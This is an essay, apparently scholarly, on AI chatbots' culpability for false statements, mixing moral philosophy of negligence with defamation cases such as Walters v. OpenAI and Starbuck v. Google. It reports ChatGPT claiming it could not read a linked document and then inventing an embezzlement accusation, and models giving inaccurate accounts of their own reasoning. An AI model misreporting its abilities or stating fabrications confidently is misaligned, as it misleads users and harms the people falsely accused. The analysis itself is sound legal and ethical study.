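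Training can distort a model's doubt without removing it. If every 55% becomes 90% and every 90% becomes 99%, the model still ranks its answers correctly, and anyone who knew the conversion could recover the original probabilities. Something like this seems to happen in at least some models. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a simple rescaling of probabilities largely repaired a post-trained model's calibration, and GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. A model that can still use this ranking to decide when to hedge may be reckless after all, even if it assigns high probabilities to its answers.

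Suppose, however, that the ranking is also lost. The base version was 55% sure of the dose, and the post-trained version is 97% sure of the same dose no matter what anyone does to it. The base version is then an awkward fourth comparator, because it has no better information than the post-trained version and usually gets fewer questions right, yet its replies would have revealed the risk.

If someone gets himself drunk and fails to notice a risk he would have noticed when sober, the Model Penal Code treats him as aware of it where recklessness is enough for the offence. The rule applies only to people who got themselves drunk, and the chatbot is more like someone whose drink was spiked, because it didn't choose its training. The trainer's carelessness therefore can't count as the chatbot's own earlier fault.

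Under the standard in *Truthful AI*, a statement is negligent if similar systems would have recognised the risk, even if the trainer took every sensible precaution. A trainer's carelessness is a separate fault, which falls under the company's duty of care, and it doesn't make a statement negligent if no similar system could have recognised the risk. So a statement can be negligent even if no person was, which is odd if negligence is supposed to be a ground for blame.

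### Blame for failing to notice

Several philosophers think that nobody deserves blame merely for failing to notice a risk. Michael Zimmerman argued in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997) that people are to blame for an unwitting wrong only if they are to blame for the ignorance behind it. Suppose a nurse misreads a chart, feels sure of the dose, and gives a child too much. She didn't choose her mistaken belief, so on Zimmerman's view any blame for it must come from something she did earlier, such as skipping a check. If she didn't realise that skipping the check was wrong, she is to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for that ignorance too. She is therefore to blame for the overdose only if it can be traced back to something she did while believing it to be wrong.

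Gideon Rosen uses a similar argument in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004) to conclude that we should hardly ever be confident that someone is to blame. He argues that people may seldom do what they clearly believe they shouldn't, and that it is very hard to tell from outside when they have.

William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that ignorance can be blameworthy even if it does not stem from a knowing wrong. In his view, a person is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given his abilities and opportunities, but failed to because of faults such as laziness or arrogance. Rosen could ask why it is reasonable to expect someone to take a step he sees no reason to take. But an arrogant man often sees no reason to check because he is arrogant, and it would be strange if that always excused him.

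In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan give two arguments that negligence is not culpable. The first is that negligent people lack control over what they fail to notice. In their example, parents preparing for a dinner party leave a small child in the bath and forget about the child. Nothing in their thoughts then prompts them to go back upstairs. The second argument concerns the reasonable person against whom negligence is judged. If he knows only what the actual person knows, he will act in the same way. If he knows all the facts, he knows what will happen and no longer faces a risk. They argue that any mixture in between is arbitrary.

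The disagreements in the comparator table seem to support the second argument. The best reply is that a mixture isn't arbitrary if there is a good reason for it. The parent relies on the chatbot for something a pharmacist could do, so it is reasonable to include current guidance in the comparison but not future discoveries. That is a reason to accept the standard, but it doesn't establish that falling short of it deserves blame.

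H. L. A. Hart argued in "Negligence, *Mens Rea* and Criminal Responsibility" (1961) that "I didn't think" is a poor excuse if the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and if he could have taken them with his own capacities. A sceptic will object that a general capacity to pay attention doesn't help someone whom nothing prompts to use it. Hart answers that self-control includes control over one's attention. A man who loses his temper also failed to use a capacity he had, and we don't excuse him on the ground that nothing prompted him to use it. This seems right for lapses that ordinary care would prevent, but less so for a single lapse by someone who is usually careful.

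Joseph Raz appeals to the "domain of secure competence", the things a person can count on being able to do. If you drop a vase while carrying it across a room, your own abilities have failed, and disowning the accident would mean disowning part of your competence. Raz's account is more convincing about responsibility than about blame, since a critic can accept that the accident is yours and still deny that you deserve blame for it.

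George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) moves further away from requiring awareness for responsibility. In one case, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there, and forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is responsible because her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her and came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her who she is. But a person's real inabilities may have the same source. A poor memory can be as much a part of someone as selfishness, yet it seems a better excuse.

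### Capacities that other people set

On Zimmerman's view, the chatbot can't be to blame for stating the dose confidently. The nurse's mistake traces back through earlier faults of her own, but the chatbot's traces back to its training, where other people made the choices. Those people may have knowingly done wrong at some point in that chain, but the chatbot would not have.

Sher's account fits the chatbot surprisingly well, because training gave the chatbot the dispositions that make it the system it is. But the same reasoning may also cover a spellchecker, whose mistakes come from the way it is built, and nobody thinks a spellchecker is responsible for its mistakes. To apply the account to a chatbot, one would need to show that the chatbot has something like attitudes, which a wrong answer alone doesn't show.

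The confident errors are a problem for Raz's account. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but chose the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. A person who knew the answer wouldn't get it wrong because they were told to be careful. Six correct answers out of six may therefore show that a model can answer a question, but not that it can do so securely.

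Hart's questions carry over best, and an investigator can test the second by repeating the parent's question with small changes. The fact that other people set the chatbot's capacities doesn't automatically excuse it, because nobody chooses the memory or upbringing he starts with, and Hart didn't require that. But an adult has had years to notice his carelessness and do something about it, an opportunity the chatbot didn't have.

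If the answers to both of Hart's questions are yes, the chatbot's answer about the dose fell below a standard it could have met. That is a good reason to call the answer negligent and to change the model. Blaming a careless person also gives him a reason to pay more attention next time, but a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training will answer the next parent in the same way unless the company corrects it.

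## The fault of the companies that build and run the model

A chatbot with fixed weights can't correct itself, so a complaint about a wrong answer has to go to the company that runs it. Judges in the leading American cases have also looked for fault in the company. They have asked what people there knew and how much care they took, rather than whether the model registered any uncertainty.

Either the company or the model can be at fault without the other. Suppose the chatbot assigns a 45% chance that the child's dose is wrong but states it flatly anyway, although its developer trained it to hedge, tested it on thousands of questions about medicines and fixed every fault that turned up. If a model can be reckless, this one was, but the people who made it may have done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the chatbot assigns a 97% chance that the wrong dose is right, and a pharmacist has written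 to the company three times to point out the error. The model had little doubt to disregard, but a manager who read the letters and did not correct the dose disregarded a risk he knew about.

A parent whose child fell ill would probably sue for negligence or over a defective product, and neither claim requires proof that anyone had doubts. Defamation cases are more informative about state of mind, because a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

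### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, describes the exchange. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it had no internet access. He tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

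ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that he knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial. Tedone's *AI one year on* (2026) lists three independent grounds for the decision: the output didn't communicate actual facts about Walters, OpenAI wasn't at fault, and Walters couldn't show a loss for which he could recover damages.

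The first ground relied heavily on disclaimers. OpenAI repeatedly warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong, and Riehl had seen the warnings and had seen it produce false information before. ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it.

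Those last warnings count against the model if one asks about its own fault. ChatGPT said that it couldn't read the document and then summarised it. Section 526 of the Restatement condemns a speaker who knows that he lacks the basis he claims, and a human assistant who behaved like this would be hard to defend under it. But the warning helped ChatGPT's maker, because it put the reader on guard.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would hallucinate. Cason answered that Walters had found no case in which a publisher was negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. She wrote that such a rule would be strict liability, because it would make OpenAI pay for every error no matter how hard it had tried to prevent errors. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

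Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that because Walters had failed to prove negligence, he had also failed to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid such errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him. AEI notes that Walters also did not show that any of OpenAI's staff could have known that this particular summary was likely to be untrue. On Cason's reading, actual malice requires someone to be aware that the specific output is probably false, not just that the system might make mistakes.

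Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak for much to be learned from it, since Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. He is also uneasy about judging OpenAI by its industry's standard, because a company of that size more or less sets the standard itself. Comparing a chatbot only with other chatbots raises the same problem.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Among other things, the statements accused him of sexual assault, of involvement in the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, and of shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't claim they are true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026.

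The ruling does not find that Google did anything wrong, because on a motion to dismiss a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Delaware requires only that success be reasonably conceivable, which is closer to "possible" than to "probable" and easier to satisfy than the federal test. For this motion, Google also accepted that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that. According to Walters's brief to Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss his case in January 2024. He lost some 16 months later.

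Unlike Walters, Starbuck says he warned the company first. In December 2023 he complained on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. An employee exchanged emails with him, but in February 2024 she told him she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He posted another complaint that month. He later sent Google's legal department two letters, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

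Neither side showed the court the letters. Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same 22 statements, that they reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Both letters came before all 22 outputs, so they could have identified those statements only if Google's AI had made the same claims earlier. Discovery, when the parties must exchange evidence, may show that it hadn't.

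Starbuck will eventually have to prove more than that the letters arrived. When the defendant is an organisation, actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in it who are responsible for the publication, so a plaintiff can't prove it by combining one employee's knowledge with another's decision. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, and articles in its own files contradicted it. The Supreme Court held that having those articles on file didn't show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew it was false.

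Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to lawyers, not to engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams replied that there is hardly any case law on how the rule works for an AI system, and that running such a system is "certainly a team effort". She was not convinced that the legal department was outside the team. Identifying a responsible person may be the hardest part of the case for Starbuck, because nobody at Google approved the sentence about the shooting the way an editor approves a newspaper article. If someone at Google decides which complaints lead to a correction, that might be the responsible person.

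Starbuck also relies on an alleged statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google said he had manipulated the chatbot into saying so. Adams would not assume he had manipulated it before discovery. She thought it possible that the system can examine its own design and had accurately reported what it found, but she said the court could revisit the question once there was evidence.

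Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had already called such statements "red herrings" on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), because the output of a company's AI isn't an admission by the company or even evidence of the facts it describes. He seems right about the evidence. Models often give inaccurate accounts of why they produced an answer, and this one was answering questions from a man who was collecting its falsehoods about him. Adams's ruling shows only that Delaware requires little of a complaint.

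Another part of her reasoning mixes the two kinds of fault. She noted that the AI allegedly invents its sources, and that courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. Courts do this because a reporter who makes up a source must know that he has made it up. But a model can make one up without anyone at the company knowing, so the invented source may be evidence about the state of the model, though not of what any person there knew.

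Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with proof of which warnings Riehl had seen. Google's disclaimers, by contrast, were not in the complaint, and Google hadn't attached them. According to Claims Journal (2026), she left the novel questions for later, including the claim that Google deliberately built in the bias.

A federal suit in Illinois raises the question of notice again. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said that James Keene had murdered three women and was serving a life sentence. He had actually served 17 months for a marijuana offence. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, a Chinese-language news report, notes that he says he repeatedly warned Google. In September 2026 the court accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and let him amend his complaint. The report doesn't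 say which grounds failed, so the decision can't yet count as a ruling on actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed the amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until late September 2026. If he can prove that, Google's staff had more than a year to act.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has ruled against Google without addressing what anyone there knew. In late May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews. When someone searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", the Overview linked them to fraud and subscription traps. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says the Overview cited a law firm's warning notice about a different company.

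The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that German courts had treated search engines as only indirectly liable for what other people's pages say. The Munich court held that an Overview is Google's own statement because it rewrites and judges the results in its own words. In this case it had also drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had built the system, offered it to the public and alone controlled its algorithms.

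The Munich court also rejected the argument that users can check the results for themselves. The Overview opened with a confident "Yes" and gave the reader little reason to check, whereas in Georgia, warnings to the reader helped defeat the claim.

German law doesn't require fault for an injunction against a false statement, though it generally does for damages. The ruling therefore decides, at least for this court, who the speaker was, but not whether the speaker was careless or reckless. The ruling also isn't final. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it plans to appeal. *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that a Berlin court, in a different context, took the opposite view in early June and treated AI Overviews as another form of search result.

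### What scholars would ask of a company

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI suggested in its defence that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". This argument is awkward for OpenAI because ChatGPT's answers are flatly worded and the reader never sees the probabilities.

Volokh rejects this kind of defence in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He writes that newspapers aren't immune from liability just because everyone knows they make mistakes. He adds that the case against the company is stronger when the output uses definite language and includes invented quotations from respected publications. A company that sold its chatbot as a toy might be in a different position, but OpenAI didn't raise billions of dollars on that basis.

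His own test focuses on what happens after a complaint. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests that liability may depend on whether the company has a reasonable way to block a falsehood after being told about it, and on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented, for example, fake quotations. Volokh thinks Starbuck might be able to show actual malice by proving that Google's executives and lawyers knew of the false statements and that the company kept publishing them.

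A law clinic that filed a brief in *Walters* also sought a position between those of the parties. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal* explains that a test based on what the company knew as the answer appeared would leave people without a remedy even if a chatbot kept repeating an accusation that the company knew about. Walters's test, which treats knowing about hallucinations as enough to establish fault, would make it practically impossible to offer a chatbot.

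A company can also receive notice about a particular user. In a suit described on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges that a man was using ChatGPT to produce defamatory, clinical-looking reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues, and that OpenAI chose not to intervene after she gave it his name. If that is true, the people who handled her complaint knew what was happening, regardless of what information the model had.

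Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, are more doubtful that the design of software can show reckless disregard. They point out that false accusations come from the way language models work, not from bad inputs. A designer's decision affects millions of future answers, none of which the designer has in mind. But in their own example, ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false statement that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, and version 4.0 did not. A company's choice is easier to criticise if it keeps offering a version that makes an error when it has another that doesn't.

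Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves argue in *Inevitable Errors* (2025) that defamation law should leave room for mistakes that no developer can prevent. In return, they would impose duties to warn users and keep records. The record-keeping duty matters here because a plaintiff who can't find out what the system said, and to whom, has little chance of proving what anyone at the company knew about it.

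A duty to warn may not achieve much by itself, since a company could satisfy it with a standing notice. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell go further and propose a general duty of truth for the providers of language models. They worry about the cumulative effect on shared knowledge of "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies or misleading references. They find only limited duties of truth in existing European law, mostly for particular sectors. Their precedents include an earlier German case about Google's autocomplete.

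Such a duty would cover errors that damage nobody's reputation, such as a wrong dose. It also wouldn't require proof of anyone's state of mind, so it would apply to careful companies as well as reckless ones. This seems reasonable for an order to correct a system, but it is harder to defend as a basis for blame.

### Knowing that some answers will be false

Every developer knows that its model will state some falsehoods, and at a billion answers a day this is practically certain. But a firm that builds a long tunnel can be practically certain that some worker will be injured, and nobody concludes that it was reckless towards each one. If the project is worthwhile and the firm takes proper precautions, the risk to each worker is justified.

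Similarly, a developer who knows in general that its model hallucinates normally knows only that any given statement has a small chance of being false, and small risks can be worth taking. Cason was therefore right to reject Walters's argument, at least on the evidence before her.

The interesting cases are those in which the responsible person knows more than that models hallucinate, but doesn't know that a particular sentence is false. One can ask what share of statements are false in the narrowest class that the person knew a statement would belong to. The figures in the table are invented.

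| What the responsible person knows | Share of such statements that are false | State of mind about any one of them |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes makes things up | 3% | Aware of a small risk |
| It often gets wrong whether a named person has a criminal record | 30% | Doubtful, and probably reckless if a filter would be cheap |
| When it invents a source for such a claim, the claim is usually wrong | 80% | Aware that the claim is probably false |
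| It has repeatedly made one false claim about one man | 100% of repetitions | Knows that the claim is false, but not when it will recur |

The "serious doubts" standard in *St. Amant* might cover the second row, but its "high degree of awareness" of probable falsity requires the third row. Nothing in *Walters* suggests that anyone at OpenAI had got beyond the first row.

A 2025 proposal for measuring corporate knowledge fits this scheme, tying recklessness to running a system despite evidence that it is unreliable. This is sensible if the evidence concerns the kind of statement that caused the harm. A report that a chatbot fails at chess problems is evidence of unreliability, but it is no reason to doubt what the chatbot says about a radio host.

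In the last row, the company has received a complaint, so it knows that the claim is false and is uncertain only about whether the model will make it again. Starbuck's case shows how much can depend on the wording of the complaint. Google learns from a letter about the white supremacist that this claim is false, and perhaps that its model is unreliable about Starbuck, but the letter doesn't mention a shooting. Some of the 22 statements are repeats, with the claim about the Capitol riot appearing four times, but they still contain at least a dozen different accusations from about two months. That looks more like a general tendency to invent things about him than like one uncorrected error, and Google could have known of the tendency without knowing of the shooting accusation. If the responsible people knew that most of the accusations their model made against Starbuck were false, they had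 reason to doubt the next one, whatever it was.

Unlike Starbuck, private individuals and ordinary businesses generally need to prove only negligence. In one pending case, a Minnesota company, LTL LED, says that Google's AI falsely claimed the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that LTL is seeking more than $100 million, and that a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. If the courts treat LTL as a private plaintiff, it could win by showing that a careful company would have caught the false claim.

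### A doubt signal that nobody uses

Suppose a company's software computes a confidence figure for every answer about a named person and stores it in a log. The chatbot accuses a politician of fraud without any qualification, and the log records a confidence of 20%. No employee looks at the log. Does the stored figure make the company reckless about that statement?

No court appears to have decided this question, and the facts of the reported cases don't raise it. The argument below is based on older rules.

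*Sullivan* weighs against the politician's case. A figure in a log is much like an article in a newspaper's files: the company has the information, but the people responsible haven't seen it. The model may have had a usable doubt about the accusation, and the company may have had a record of that doubt, even if no person doubted the accusation.

The answer changes if somebody studied the log. An engineer might report that accusations with a confidence below 30% are false four times in five, and the head of product might read the report and keep showing them without a caveat because users find caveats annoying. She may never have seen the sentence about the politician, but she is like an editor who knows that four fifths of the stories in a tray are false and prints them all unread. He could hardly say that he had no serious doubts about any of them. A court that followed Cason's wording strictly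 might still require awareness of the specific output, which would let the editor benefit from not reading the stories.

The comparison works only if the signal is good. A manager who ignores a figure as weak as Gemma's in Kumaran and colleagues' tests has ignored little useful information.

An unused signal could matter more in a negligence case. Walters lost on negligence partly because he couldn't say what a reasonable publisher would have done. A plaintiff who found the log could argue that a reasonable publisher would have added a caveat, or withheld the accusation, whenever the figure was low. The company already had the measurement, so it couldn't easily argue that getting it was too expensive. It could argue that the figures were unreliable, or that caveats would have appeared on too many true statements, and a court could test both claims against the log.

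This gives companies a reason not to measure doubt. Lidsky and Daves's duty to keep records would help only if it covered these measurements as well as the conversations. Under *Global-Tech*, a company that never built a detector would probably be no worse than indifferent. A company that saw its detector's first alarming results and switched it off to avoid seeing more would come much closer to wilful blindness.

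A similar claim about missing caveats has already reached the courts. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a federal suit in California by the owner of a bridal design business, who paid for ChatGPT and used it for strategy and documents. She says she reasonably expected its output to be accurate and "appropriately qualified". These are only allegations. If the case reaches discovery, her lawyers could ask OpenAI whether it had any measure of how doubtful the advice was, and who knew.
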